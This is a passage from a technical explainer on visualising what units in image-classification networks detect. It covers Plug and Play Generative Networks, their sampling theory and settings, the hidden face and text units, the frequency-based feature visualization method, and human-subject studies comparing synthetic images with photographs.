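The estimate gets worse with more noise. At σ = 1, the best guess is 0.25 and the formula gives −0.25. This is the correct gradient for a different distribution, the bell curve with variance 2 that results from adding the noise to the clean values. *Learning Generative Models using Denoising Density Estimators* (2020) states the general result that the best possible denoiser gives the gradient for the data after smoothing by the noise. A smaller σ therefore gives a more accurate gradient, but only near the data, where the autoencoder was trained.

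Much the same argument applies in thousands of dimensions. Natural images occupy a thin region of the space of possible images, so random noise nearly always pushes an image out of it. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) describes the corrections as a field of arrows pointing back towards the region where the examples concentrate.

*AR-DAE* (2020) traces the connection to Pascal Vincent, who showed in 2011 that training certain denoising autoencoders amounts to fitting the gradient of a smoothed log density. In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012), Alain and Bengio extended this result to denoising autoencoders of any design, in the limit of small noise. Bengio later co-authored PPGN.

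Replacing the prior's gradient in the update with this correction, and absorbing σ² into ε₁, gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · (R(xₜ) − xₜ) + ε₂ · ∂log p(c|xₜ)/∂xₜ + N(0, ε₃²)

### Five versions

Nguyen and colleagues compared five versions of the sampler, including DGN-AM as a baseline. They ran long chains for classes such as "planetarium" and judged the results by eye. All versions except PPGN-x change a code at each step instead of changing pixels directly. The code is written as h here because y now stands for a label. G is the generator, and E is the part of AlexNet that turns an image into its fc6 code.

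| Version | Source of the prior's gradient | ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ |
|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | denoising autoencoder for images | 1, 10⁵, 25.6 |
| DGN-AM | none in this comparison | 0, 1, 10⁻¹⁷ |
| PPGN-h | denoising autoencoder for codes | 10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵ |
| Joint PPGN-h | G followed by E, trained with noise | 10⁻⁵, 1, and the noise used in training |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | G followed by E, trained without noise | 10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷ |

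PPGN-x is the most direct use of the theory. The team trained a small convolutional autoencoder on ImageNet photographs with added noise, then used it to sample pixels. The images grew blurry over time, which suggests the autoencoder had learned a poor model of photographs. The sampling chain also mixed badly, changing only slightly over hundreds of steps.

Earlier research had found that chains mix faster in the higher layers of a network than among pixels, so the team sampled fc6 codes instead. They started from DGN-AM, whose published settings use few steps and shrink the step size as the search proceeds. These settings suit a search for one good picture but prevent a long chain. With a constant step size, DGN-AM gave somewhat worse pictures and showed nearly the same image after many steps.

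PPGN-h adds a learned prior for codes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder to compress the 4,096 numbers to 500 and expand them again, with noise of about 10% of the average fc6 activation. Successive images differed more than they had with PPGN-x, but they were no better or more varied than DGN-AM's. Larger autoencoders did not help. They concluded that the autoencoder had not learned the distribution of codes well, perhaps because nothing in its design restricts what a code can be.

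Joint PPGN-h makes the autoencoder draw a picture on the way. It sends the code through G to produce an image, and sends the image through E to get a code back. The correction is then

E(G(h)) − h

The paper writes this loop in the opposite order, as G(E(·)), but a comment in the released code gives the formula above and calls it an "upside down" autoencoder (quoted in CreateAMind, 2018, *最强生成模型PPGN代码开放*).

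Suppose the condition term has pushed h to a code that no photograph would produce. G was trained to generate natural-looking images, so it generates the closest natural-looking image it can. AlexNet is likely to encode that image as a more typical code, and the correction moves h slightly towards it. Joint PPGN-h can therefore use what the generator has learned about images, whereas PPGN-h had to learn the regularities of fc6 codes from the codes alone.

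To make this loop a proper denoising autoencoder, the team kept E fixed and retrained G with noise in the code, the pool5 features and the pixels. They added a loss for failing to recover the original code. Chains from the resulting model, Joint PPGN-h, mixed much faster than those from the earlier versions and produced better images.

The team then removed parts of this training to find out which mattered. Without the adversarial loss, the images were blurrier. Of the feature losses they compared, the one at pool5 gave the best images, and adding another at fc6 did not improve them. Training without noise and without the loss on the recovered code gave the best images overall. This version, called Noiseless Joint PPGN-h, produced chains that mixed slightly more slowly than those from Joint PPGN-h, but still much faster than DGN-AM's. The team used it for their main results, and "PPGN" alone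 usually refers to this version.

Without the extra noise and losses, the generator is trained in the same way as DGN-AM's. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the learned prior is the only difference between the two methods. PPGN therefore gets its extra variety from networks that DGN-AM already had. It encodes each generated image and compares the result with the code that produced the image.

The generator's training may also have contributed to the variety. Ordinary GANs often fail to produce whole kinds of image, because the generator only has to fool the discriminator and can do so with a limited range of images. PPGN's generator is also trained to rebuild each photograph from its code, so it is penalised for leaving any out. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for PPGN's success with all 1,000 classes. The generator also limits which facets PPGN can show, since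 each facet has to be a kind of image it can produce.

### Setting the weight of the prior

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the prior contributes by starting chains from the code of a real photograph, with planetarium as the target class, and varying ε₁ while keeping ε₂ at 1 and ε₃ at 10⁻¹⁷.

At ε₁ = 0, the chain did not mix. As ε₁ rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, it moved more quickly from one planetarium to another. *Plug and Play Generative Networks*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the code's instructions, describes the images at 10⁻³ as having a "more abstract style". At 10⁻¹, the prior overwhelmed the condition, and the chain moved among generic images unrelated to planetariums. The team chose 10⁻⁵ because it gave the best quality and diversity for many classes. One caption in the paper gives the first two weights in reverse order, but the main text and the code's default use 10⁻⁵ for the prior.

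The autoencoder correction has a weight of only 10⁻⁵, against 1 for the condition term, but it can still matter because the two terms also differ in size. Once the condition network gives the class a probability of, say, 99.9%, log p(c|x) has little room to rise and its gradient is close to zero. The correction does not shrink for that reason, so it could then move the code between different images of the class. The condition term would grow again whenever the class probability fell. A logit has no upper limit, so its gradient would keep pushing the code towards stronger responses. Nguyen and colleagues do not test this explanation.

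The choice of weights depends on how the images look, as it did for the hand-made priors. According to Ecosyste.ms, anyone studying a different condition network should try a range of values for all three weights and keep those that give the best images.

### How good and how varied the images are

For the class "volcano", the team ran ten chains of 200 steps, which gave 2,000 images. They discarded those with a class probability below 0.97 and displayed 400 of the rest, picked at random. Some volcanoes were dormant and others were erupting, with smoke ranging from white through orange to black. The scenes included glaciers, green forests and night skies. Generated pool tables had green, blue or red felt and appeared from different angles. The team selected some of the published pictures, but also showed one random image for each of 120 random classes.

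They also computed several standard scores. Inception accuracy is the share of images that Google's Inception classifier assigns to the intended class. The Inception score is higher when that classifier is confident about each image and the images as a whole cover many classes. MS-SSIM measures how similar two images are at several levels of detail, so a lower average within a class means more variety. The last column of the table counts the classes whose images vary more by MS-SSIM than the least varied class of real photographs. AC-GAN, a 2016 network that generates an image directly from a class label, had produced the highest-resolution images the team knew of that covered all of ImageNet's classes.

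| Images | Width in pixels | Inception accuracy | Inception score | MS-SSIM | Classes above the minimum variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 |
| PPGN | 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 | 10.1% | not given | not given | 847 |

Inception recognised PPGN's images far more reliably than AC-GAN's, and the gap changed little when the images were reduced to the same size. The comparison somewhat favours PPGN, because its search directly raises the confidence of a classifier trained on the same classes. Testing with Inception, a different network from AlexNet, gives some protection against images that exploit AlexNet's peculiarities, but some fooling images transfer between networks.

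PPGN's images were no more varied than AC-GAN's, and at the smaller size fewer of its classes exceeded the minimum variety. Bad images can score well on this measure, since two unrecognisable pictures of the same class may have little in common. Comparison with real photographs is more informative. By every score, PPGN's images were less varied or less recognisable than the photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues put 60 random volcano photographs beside 60 random PPGN volcanoes, the photographs were visibly more diverse.

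For visualising units, the most important claim is that PPGN gives more varied images than DGN-AM. The table has no row for DGN-AM, so this claim is based on comparing pictures side by side. The pictures differ greatly, but without a score we can't tell how much of the gap between DGN-AM and real photographs PPGN closed.

Nguyen and colleagues also combined the same sampler with a captioning network to produce images from written descriptions, with mixed results. They used the sampler to fill in missing patches of photographs as well.

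### How far this is really sampling

The final version of PPGN departs too far from the theory for its samples to show the facets of a class in their natural proportions. If it sampled correctly and had a good enough prior, a facet that accounts for 30% of the natural images assigned to a class would appear in about 30% of the samples.

The missing reject step is probably the least serious problem. *Langevin Cooling for Domain Translation* (2020), which uses MALA-approx for a different task, notes that convergence to the correct distribution requires that step. Nguyen and colleagues defend leaving it out by citing stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a related method that also accepts every move. The defence doesn't fully apply, because that method shrinks its steps over time and computes each gradient from a random batch of data, which adds noise. PPGN keeps its step size constant, and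 its networks are frozen while it samples, so a given code always produces the same gradient. However, the bell-curve example suggests that the error can be small when the steps are small.

The separate weights and the tiny noise have much larger effects. For small steps, a chain with weights ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ settles into a distribution proportional to

p(h)^(2ε₁/ε₃²) · p(c|h)^(2ε₂/ε₃²)

MALA's weights make both powers equal to 1. Larger powers exaggerate the differences between high and low probabilities. In the two-peak example, raising the distribution to the power of 10 would cut the second basin's share of the samples from 38% to less than 1%. PPGN's final weights give a power of 2 × 10²⁹ for the prior and 2 × 10³⁴ for the condition, so practically all the probability would lie at a single highest point. Matching a prior weight of 10⁻⁵ would require noise with a standard deviation of about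 0.0045, but PPGN uses 10⁻¹⁷. Adding 10⁻¹⁷ to a number near 1 has no effect in ordinary double-precision arithmetic.

The final version's images keep changing, although by this calculation it should behave like gradient ascent and settle at a peak. Noise can't be the reason, because DGN-AM hardly moved with the same amount of noise in the comparison. Raising the noise in steps up to 10⁻¹ also made the images worse without reliably speeding up the mixing. The variety must therefore come mainly from the prior term.

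The theory does not explain how a prior term can keep a chain moving without noise. Nguyen and colleagues call the fast mixing "a bit weird and surprising" on the project's web page. This may be partly because E(G(h)) − h is not the gradient of a log density. The proof by Alain and Bengio concerns autoencoders trained to remove small amounts of noise or with an equivalent penalty, and the final version of PPGN had neither. Alain and Bengio also note that an autoencoder's correction need not be the gradient of any density. Such corrections can move a point in circles indefinitely, which no true gradient can do. Steps that are too large can also keep a chain from settling by making it overshoot a peak repeatedly.

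When Nguyen and colleagues added noise to the codes of real photographs, the generator still produced much the same images, even with noise as high as 20% of the average fc6 activation. G and E therefore tend to undo small disturbances, although nobody trained them to do so. This supports the claim that the correction points towards realistic codes. Correct sampling also requires the size of the correction to match the slope of log p(h), and this result is not evidence for that.

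Xu, Acuña and Duvenaud (2016), in *Generating Class-conditional Images with Gradient-based Inference*, used stricter samplers with DGN-AM's generator. These were MALA, including the reject step, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a related method that gives the moving point momentum. They could compute the accept-or-reject ratio because they assumed a simple bell-curve prior for the code. Their images were also more varied than DGN-AM's, with one beacon shown against a sunset and one lipstick alongside other make-up. Sampling took 6,000 iterations, compared with 200 for DGN-AM.

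Xu and colleagues also measured realism with a GAN's discriminator. The average log probability it assigned to an image being real was −6.00 for DGN-AM, −7.96 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and −9.79 for MALA. They describe these values as very close, but the gap between −6.00 and −9.79 is a factor of about 44 in probability. Clipping the code, as DGN-AM does, improved MALA's figure to −5.53. A likely reason is that the bell-curve prior makes half of the numbers in an fc6 code negative, which real fc6 activations never are, so even a perfect sampler would produce codes that no photograph does. PPGN has a much better prior, but its sampler is much less accurate.

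The word "sampling" describes the origin of PPGN's update rule better than it describes what the final version does. The method is closer to a search that a learned correction keeps moving, and each image it passes is a candidate for one of the unit's facets. If seven of ten bell peppers in a chain are green, it doesn't follow that 70% of the images the unit responds to show green peppers. The unit may also have facets that the chain never reached. A researcher can check any one image more easily, by running it through the network and reading the unit's activation.

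## What PPGN showed about hidden filters

Nguyen and colleagues tried PPGN on two hidden filters in AlexNet's conv5 layer. Yosinski's team had already identified unit 196 as a face detector and unit 243 as a text detector. To aim the sampler at a hidden filter, Nguyen's team replaced the class probability with the filter's share of a softmax over all 256 channels at one position:

s = exp(a) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

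Here a is the filter's activation, and the sum covers every channel at that position, including the filter itself. For each of the two units, the team then ran ten chains of 200 steps and displayed 400 random images, as it had for the volcano class, but this time it discarded images in which the filter's share was below 0.97. It arranged the 400 in a grid with similar images next to each other.

### Faces, masks and houses

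The grid for unit 196 contained human faces from different angles, with and without hats, as well as dog faces, masks and houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. Another image looked like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. The copy of the code's instructions on Ecosyste.ms shows a smaller set of 30 samples for the same unit, with a yellow house near the centre.

The mixture of species was not new, since Yosinski's team had already found that a face unit in CaffeNet responded to both human and lion faces, as Nguyen and colleagues mention in their survey. The houses were unexpected, and they are the best argument for sampling many images. Anyone who saw only a picture of a face would reasonably conclude that the unit responds only to faces. The houses suggest that it responds to a looser pattern, perhaps two dark spots side by side on a paler area. Covering the windows one at a time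 in photographs of real houses would test that guess.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that finding such facets can help predict some of a network's failures. They also report several facets for the text unit but don't describe each one.

Earlier methods had produced one type of image per unit, except for Multifaceted Feature Visualization, which produced a more varied set of lower quality. Nguyen and colleagues judged PPGN's images to be better than both, but they compared them by eye, without a diversity score for either unit.

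Multifaceted Feature Visualization starts each facet from real photographs that activate the unit. PPGN does not need a set of photographs for each unit, and its sampling chains can reach facets that nobody thought to look for. But a sampled facet is not linked to any real photograph, so a researcher has to check separately that it occurs in real images.

### What the 0.97 cut keeps

The 0.97 cut determines which images a viewer sees, so it's worth working out what an image needs to pass. Rearranging the softmax formula gives the condition

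a ≥ 3.48 + ln Σ exp(aⱼ)

where the sum now covers only the other 255 channels, and 3.48 is the logarithm of 0.97/0.03.

| Other channels at the same position | Activation the target needs |
|---|---|
| all 255 at 0 | 9.0 |
| one at 8, the rest at 0 | 11.6 |
| ten at 8, the rest at 0 | 13.8 |
| one at 100, the rest at 0 | 103.5 |

The cut is strict at low activations. A target channel at 10 passes if every other channel is inactive, but fails if even one other is at 8. The sampling therefore favours images that activate the target and few other channels, and misses images in which the target is active alongside others.

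When activations are high, an image can pass the cut with only a narrow lead. Conv5 activations can be very large. In *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2019) used PPGN's generator to study what is apparently the same face unit in CaffeNet (they call it 197, probably because they count from 1). Their images activated it at levels between 170 and 300. If the target channel's activation is 200 and a second channel's is 196, the target's share is about 98% and the image passes, although the second channel is almost as active. If the second channel's activation is 198, the share falls to 88% and the image fails.

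The threshold also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we halve all the weights and biases in conv5 and double the weights that fc6 applies to its output, the two changes cancel and the network's classifications stay the same. But every conv5 activation is now half as large, so a lead of 4 becomes a lead of 2, and an image that passed the threshold before may now fail. The scale of a class probability isn't arbitrary in this way, because rescaling the class scores would change the network's confidence.

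The sampler has a related bias, because its condition term weakens as the share s rises, just as it does for a class unit. In the gradient of log s, the target's own activation has a weight of 1 − s, which is only 0.03 at a share of 0.97. Once the filter's activation is well above the others in its layer, the condition term does little to increase it further. PPGN's images show what makes the filter respond more strongly than the others at one position, which may differ from what activates it most.

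### Selective and strong stimuli

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues defend this preference for selective images for the same reason as in the hartebeest example. An image that merely activates a hidden filter strongly might show features that dozens of other filters share. They add that neuroscientists also prefer selective stimuli.

This argument is stronger for output units than for hidden ones. ImageNet training gives each photograph one correct label, so a higher probability for "hartebeest" must lower the combined probability of "impala" and the other classes. Conv5 channels aren't constrained in this way. Each fc6 unit adds up weighted contributions from all of them, and recognising a dog in a photograph may require the fur, eye and ear channels to be active together.

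Suppose an image of a dog's face drives the face unit to 200, while a fur channel at the same position reaches 230. The face unit's share is then practically zero, so PPGN discards the image, even though fc6 receives the same signal of 200 from the face unit whether or not the fur channel is active. A facet that strongly activates the unit could therefore be missing from the grid if another channel nearly always responds to it more strongly. The grid for unit 196 does include dog faces, so PPGN can't have discarded all of them for this reason.

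Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán avoid the competition by setting limits on the raw activation. They look for varied, natural-looking images that keep a unit's activation between two chosen values, and call this collection the unit's inverse set. Their method starts from ten random codes and adjusts them until all ten images fall within the range, while pushing the images apart. It then takes further steps, keeping the images that remain within the range, until it has 500.

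Images that gave the face unit an activation between 170 and 200 mostly showed human faces, while furry dog faces appeared between 260 and 300. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán concluded that the unit prefers faces with fur. A search for the strongest response would therefore tend to show a dog and miss the people, just as the search in the two-peak example misses the lower peak. PPGN's grid contained both kinds of face, perhaps partly because PPGN does not require the strongest response.

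The ranking of dogs above people is less certain, because the generator may have influenced it. ImageNet contains over a hundred classes of dog and no general class for people, so the generator has probably learned to draw dogs better, and a better drawing might activate the unit more strongly. Comparing the unit's responses to photographs of both would show whether the unit itself responds more strongly to dogs.

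The same method can also generate images that activate two units together, whereas PPGN's softmax rewards the opposite. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán constrained the face unit's activation to between 260 and 300 and the "toilet paper" class unit's to between 20 and 50. The resulting images had a face in the middle. Such a test can show how a filter's preferred pattern combines with another unit's, but it only covers the pairs researchers choose to test.

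### What two familiar units can establish

Units 196 and 243 both had labels before PPGN generated images for them, as did a third hidden filter, conv5 unit 182 in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Earlier research had identified unit 182 as a food detector, according to Ecosyste.ms, which shows 30 samples for it. These filters are reasonable choices for a demonstration because viewers can compare the images with the known labels, but these examples do not test whether PPGN can reveal the purpose of an unfamiliar filter.

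Knowing the label can also affect what people see. Two windows and a door look like a face to someone who expects a face detector. If the same grid had been labelled "building detector", the houses might have seemed ordinary and the faces surprising. A fairer test would be to show the images to people who did not know the label, ask them what the unit responds to, and check their answers against new photographs.

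Even for these two units, nobody measured how many facets PPGN missed. One could estimate this by collecting real images that strongly activate a unit, sorting them into kinds, and counting the kinds that don't appear among the samples. Without such a count, the variety in the grid shows that the unit has several facets, but not whether PPGN found nearly all of them.

The number of images is a poor guide to their variety, because each chain changes gradually and, as Nguyen and colleagues warn, consecutive samples are often alike. Suppose each chain moves to a new kind of image every 50 steps. Ten chains of 200 steps would then produce 2,000 images but make only about 40 separate visits to any kind of image. A facet that accounts for 5% of visits would have a 13% chance of never appearing (0.95⁴⁰). That chance would be 60% if the chains never left their first kind of image, and negligible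 with 2,000 independent samples. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that giving each chain different weights could increase the variety, but they kept the same weights for simplicity.

A comparison on class units suggests that PPGN does miss some variety. For the "toilet paper" class, PPGN mostly drew single rolls, either standing alone or on a holder. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán's method, with the same generator, also drew packaged rolls in various quantities and wrappings. They measured variety by the average distance between the images' fc6 codes:

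| Class unit | Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán | PPGN |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| Cardoon | 6.00 | 4.99 |
| Toilet paper | 5.83 | 4.79 |

Their method directly makes images differ more on this same measure, so the higher scores are partly by design. The packaged rolls are better evidence, because they show that the generator could produce a facet that PPGN's chains rarely or never reached.

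Any method that uses this generator may be unable to show some other facets. When Nguyen and colleagues combined PPGN with a captioning network, it produced poor images for "people" and "giraffe", neither of which is a class in the generator's training data. The captioning network may have been part of the cause. But the difficulty with people matters for a face unit, because the green hair above a flesh-coloured patch could be a badly generated person. The unit did respond to that image, but not every badly generated image shows a separate kind of thing that the unit detects.

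Nguyen and colleagues found that when PPGN filled in missing parts of photographs, it often failed to match the fine detail around the gap. They suggest that fc6 codes mostly describe the overall structure of objects. A text unit may depend on the shape and spacing of thin strokes, which the generator could have trouble varying precisely. If so, the grid for unit 243 would show more variety in signs, packets and backgrounds than in the writing.

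Like DGN-AM, PPGN generates a whole scene even for a unit that receives input from only part of it. For a unit at the centre of conv5, almost half the image lies outside the theoretical receptive field. Nguyen and colleagues list different backgrounds and shirt colours among the variations for the face unit, but some of this variation may lie outside the field, where it can't affect the unit. Variation inside the field is more useful because it shows how the image can change while the unit still responds.

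### Other uses on hidden units

Nguyen and colleagues' survey describes a 2018 experiment by Malakhova that used PPGN to reconstruct preferred images for neurons in macaques. The images showed eyes for neurons that earlier work had linked to face detection. The experiment extends the method from artificial units to living neurons, but again earlier work had already labelled the neurons.

A broader test of hidden units gave much less encouraging results. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, used the released PPGN code to make 100 images for each unit they tested in AlexNet's conv5, fc6 and fc8. Each image came from a separate 200-step run, so the images were not neighbouring samples from one chain. They then showed people each unit's images in a ten-by-ten panel. People could consistently interpret the images for fewer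 than 5% of the conv5 and fc6 units.

That makes the face and text detectors look like unusually clear cases. The settings may explain part of the result. Gale and colleagues used the code's defaults, which Nguyen's team had chosen by looking at images for output classes, and different weights might have given clearer images for some hidden units. A varied set of images is also harder to describe than a single one, and a unit that responds to both faces and houses may have no simple name even when every image is sharp.

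## Weaker priors and tests with human subjects

When people can't interpret PPGN's images of a hidden unit, the generator may be part of the reason. In 2017, three years before the test by Gale and colleagues, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert raised a general doubt about learned generators. Their article, *Feature Visualization*, presented a method with a much weaker prior. This method soon became the usual way to visualise hidden channels, and other researchers then tested whether its images help people predict what a channel responds to.

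### From noise to photographs

*Feature Visualization* places the known methods on a scale of how strongly they restrict the image. Unrestricted search over pixels is at the weak end and produces noise. Penalties on fine detail, such as blur and total variation, come next, followed by jitter and other random transformations. Learned priors, including those in DGN-AM and PPGN, are near the strong end. Dataset examples are the most restricted, because the search can only return photographs already in the dataset.

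With a weak prior, most of what appears in the image is there because it raises the activation, but the image may look unlike anything the network receives in use. A strong prior makes the image realistic but may add things that only tend to accompany what the unit detects, like the branch under the bird. Olah and his co-authors agreed that learned priors gave the most photorealistic images, and that sampling from a generative model worked very well for showing diversity. But they objected that a viewer may be unable to tell which details come from the network and which from the prior.

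### Searching over frequencies

Without a generator, Olah's team needed another way to suppress noise. They did not fully understand why the noise forms, but thought that pooling, and filters that move several pixels at a time, were an important cause. Each filter in AlexNet's first layer, for example, is 11 pixels wide and moves four pixels at a time, so along any row, three out of every four pixels fall under three filter positions and the fourth falls under only two. Pixels under more positions tend to receive larger gradients, so the search can imprint a fine grid on the image whatever the unit detects.

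Olah's team addressed this by searching over the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixel values. Any image is a sum of such patterns, ranging from broad, gradual changes in brightness to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each. In photographs, the broad patterns are much stronger than the fine ones, so the team scaled the strengths to make the same step produce a large change in a broad pattern and a small change in a fine one.

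Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show the effect. Take the activation 3x₁ − 2x₂ from the DGN-AM example, for which a search over pixels brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. We can describe the same pixels by a broad pattern s, in which both brighten together, and a fine pattern d, in which one brightens as the other darkens:

x₁ = (s + d)/√2 and x₂ = (s − d)/√2

Suppose s varies ten times as much as d in photographs. The search then adjusts u and d, where s = 10u. The gradient is 10/√2 ≈ 7.1 for u and 5/√2 ≈ 3.5 for d, so a step of size ε changes s by about 71ε and d by 3.5ε. The two pixels brighten by 52.5ε and 47.5ε, so very little of the alternation remains.

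The red, green and blue values of a pixel also tend to rise and fall together in photographs. The team measured these correlations in the training images and searched over combinations of colours that vary independently.

Mathematicians call such a change of variables preconditioning. It does not move the peaks of the activation, but it changes the search's route and can stretch or shrink the basins of attraction, so the search may end at a different peak. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient consistently favours them, whereas a generator may be unable to produce them at all. Olah's team could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. In practice, every search stops after a limited number of steps, so slowing the growth of fine patterns has much the same effect as penalising them.

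The other part of the method is robustness to small transformations. Before each of the 2,560 steps, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to five degrees and shifts it again by up to eight pixels. Like the jitter in DeepDream, these changes weaken noise that depends on exact pixel positions. Combining these transformations with preconditioning gave better images than preconditioning alone.

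The resulting prior contains the colour correlations of photographs and the typical strength of each frequency in them. But it contains no information about beaks or windows, so if a beak appears in an image, the network under study probably contributed to it.

### Why the method spread

A researcher could apply this method to a new network without training a generator for it, which matters because DGN-AM's generator had given weaker images for GoogLeNet and ResNet than for CaffeNet. Olah's team also released their code as the Lucid library and published images for every channel in GoogLeNet, so readers did not have to rely on a few selected examples. The method suited hidden channels because a repeated texture or curve can show what a filter detects without a coherent scene around it.

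Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* claimed that the team could visualise what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects. The article was more cautious, concluding that such images alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Four months later, Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) acknowledged that the earlier work had not explained how neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

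### The case for a learned prior

Defenders of learned priors can reply that every recognisable image depends on some prior, including the images in *Feature Visualization*. That article's scale also places dataset examples beyond learned priors, so anyone who rejects PPGN's images because they may contain misleading details should be even more suspicious of photographs. Yet researchers routinely use photographs to check synthetic images. The altered-image test with DGN-AM also showed that a generator's output can follow the unit closely, at least for output units.

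This is a good reason not to rule out learned priors, but we still can't be sure where a detail came from. We know that a photograph contains irrelevant things, so we compare several and look for what they share. A synthetic image seems to show more directly what the unit detects, so a viewer may read too much into a beak that the generator added. Comparing images made with a weak prior and a strong one would help, as comparing two generators did in the macaque experiments.

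### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well the 2017 method's images help people predict a channel's response. Each trial concerned one channel in GoogLeNet. In the standard version, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate the channel and nine that activate it very weakly. They also saw two new photographs, one that activates the channel very strongly and one that activates it very weakly, and had to pick the one with the higher activation. The reference images were either synthetic or other photographs. A control condition had no reference images.

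The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels. The researchers drew 36 of these at random from nine layers and chose the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Without reference images, participants did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants were right in 82% of trials with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs. If they either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. On the trials they got right, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster.

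A second experiment used 80 channels and 23 participants, 13 of whom had no relevant expertise. It also varied the number of reference images.

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second | nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second | one strong | 73% | 64–65% |

The synthetic images clearly carry information about the channels. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* measures an explanation's usefulness by how much it raises the accuracy of people's predictions, and the synthetic images in the first experiment raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points. But Borowski's team had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they did better.

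Experts did no better than other participants. The channels chosen for their clear images had at most a small advantage over the random ones, so the result does not depend much on which channels the team picked.

Results for individual channels were more mixed. For one channel, four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images and nine did with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel are too few to prove much, but they suggest that each kind of image can help where the other fails.

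The synthetic reference images activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the search at the photographs' activation level, the resulting images had little contrast and showed almost nothing meaningful. So the synthetic images become recognisable only at activations far above those that real photographs produce. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that networks also process such images differently from photographs, which may partly explain why the synthetic images are less helpful.

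### Whether the test favours photographs

Participants in this test had to judge photographs, which may have given an advantage to those who had seen photographs as references. They could succeed by noticing anything the reference photographs had in common, whether or not it caused the response. If a channel detected feathers, for example, its strongest dataset examples would mostly show birds, and the photograph participants had to pick would probably show a bird too. Someone who thought the channel detected beaks would still choose correctly.

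Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that explanations of a network are mainly for understanding how it behaves on natural images, which is sound if the aim is to predict responses to ordinary photographs. They also pointed out that supporters of synthetic images say they show more precisely what a unit responds to, and that this supposed advantage did not help participants. This reply is less convincing, because precision has little value in a test where a correlated feature works as well as the real cause.

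### Covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that depends on knowing what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about 16% of the image. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to decide which copy activated the channel more. For example, someone who knew that the channel detected feathers would choose the copy showing more of the feathers, even if its square hid the beak.

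The team tested 18 channels from nine layers, with 50 paid online participants in each of five groups. One group saw the 2017 method's synthetic images and another saw photographs. A third saw five photographs and four synthetic images. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that most activated the channel, and the fifth saw no reference images.

Participants shown synthetic images were right in 67% or 68% of trials (the paper gives both figures). The other groups with reference images, including those shown photographs, scored 66% to 67%, and the group without any scored 60%. The synthetic images therefore produced about one extra correct answer in every 14 trials. Simple rules that ignored the reference images, such as picking the copy in which the square hid less of the main object, were right 63% of the time.

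The paper's two first authors also took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. The test has a limited ability to detect what people have learned, because a square of fixed size may cover only part of the important feature or leave much of it visible in both copies. Participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. Even the blurred photographs, which pointed directly to the important patch, gave no advantage over ordinary ones. A score of 67% could therefore come from people who understood the channel fairly well but found the question hard to answer.

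The result still counts against the claim that synthetic images isolate causes better than photographs do, because synthetic images should have had an advantage on this kind of question. The mixed set did no better either, so this experiment does not support the idea that the two kinds of image complement each other.

Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the earlier choice between two photographs with 260 online participants and a subset of the original channels. Accuracy was 84% with photographs as references and 65% with synthetic images. Photographs had a large advantage in this task, where a correlated feature was enough to find the answer, and none in the occlusion test, where participants had to locate the cause. We would expect this pattern if part of the photographs' advantage came from correlated features. But the occlusion test was also much harder, which may have narrowed the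 differences between all the groups.

### Newer networks and harder questions

All of these results were for GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested units from nine networks by having people choose between two photographs. There were two reasons to expect newer networks to be easier to interpret. Larger networks have more units, so they may not need to represent several features with one unit. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on more familiar features.

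The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and two were first trained on 400 million images from the web. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people per unit. In all, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

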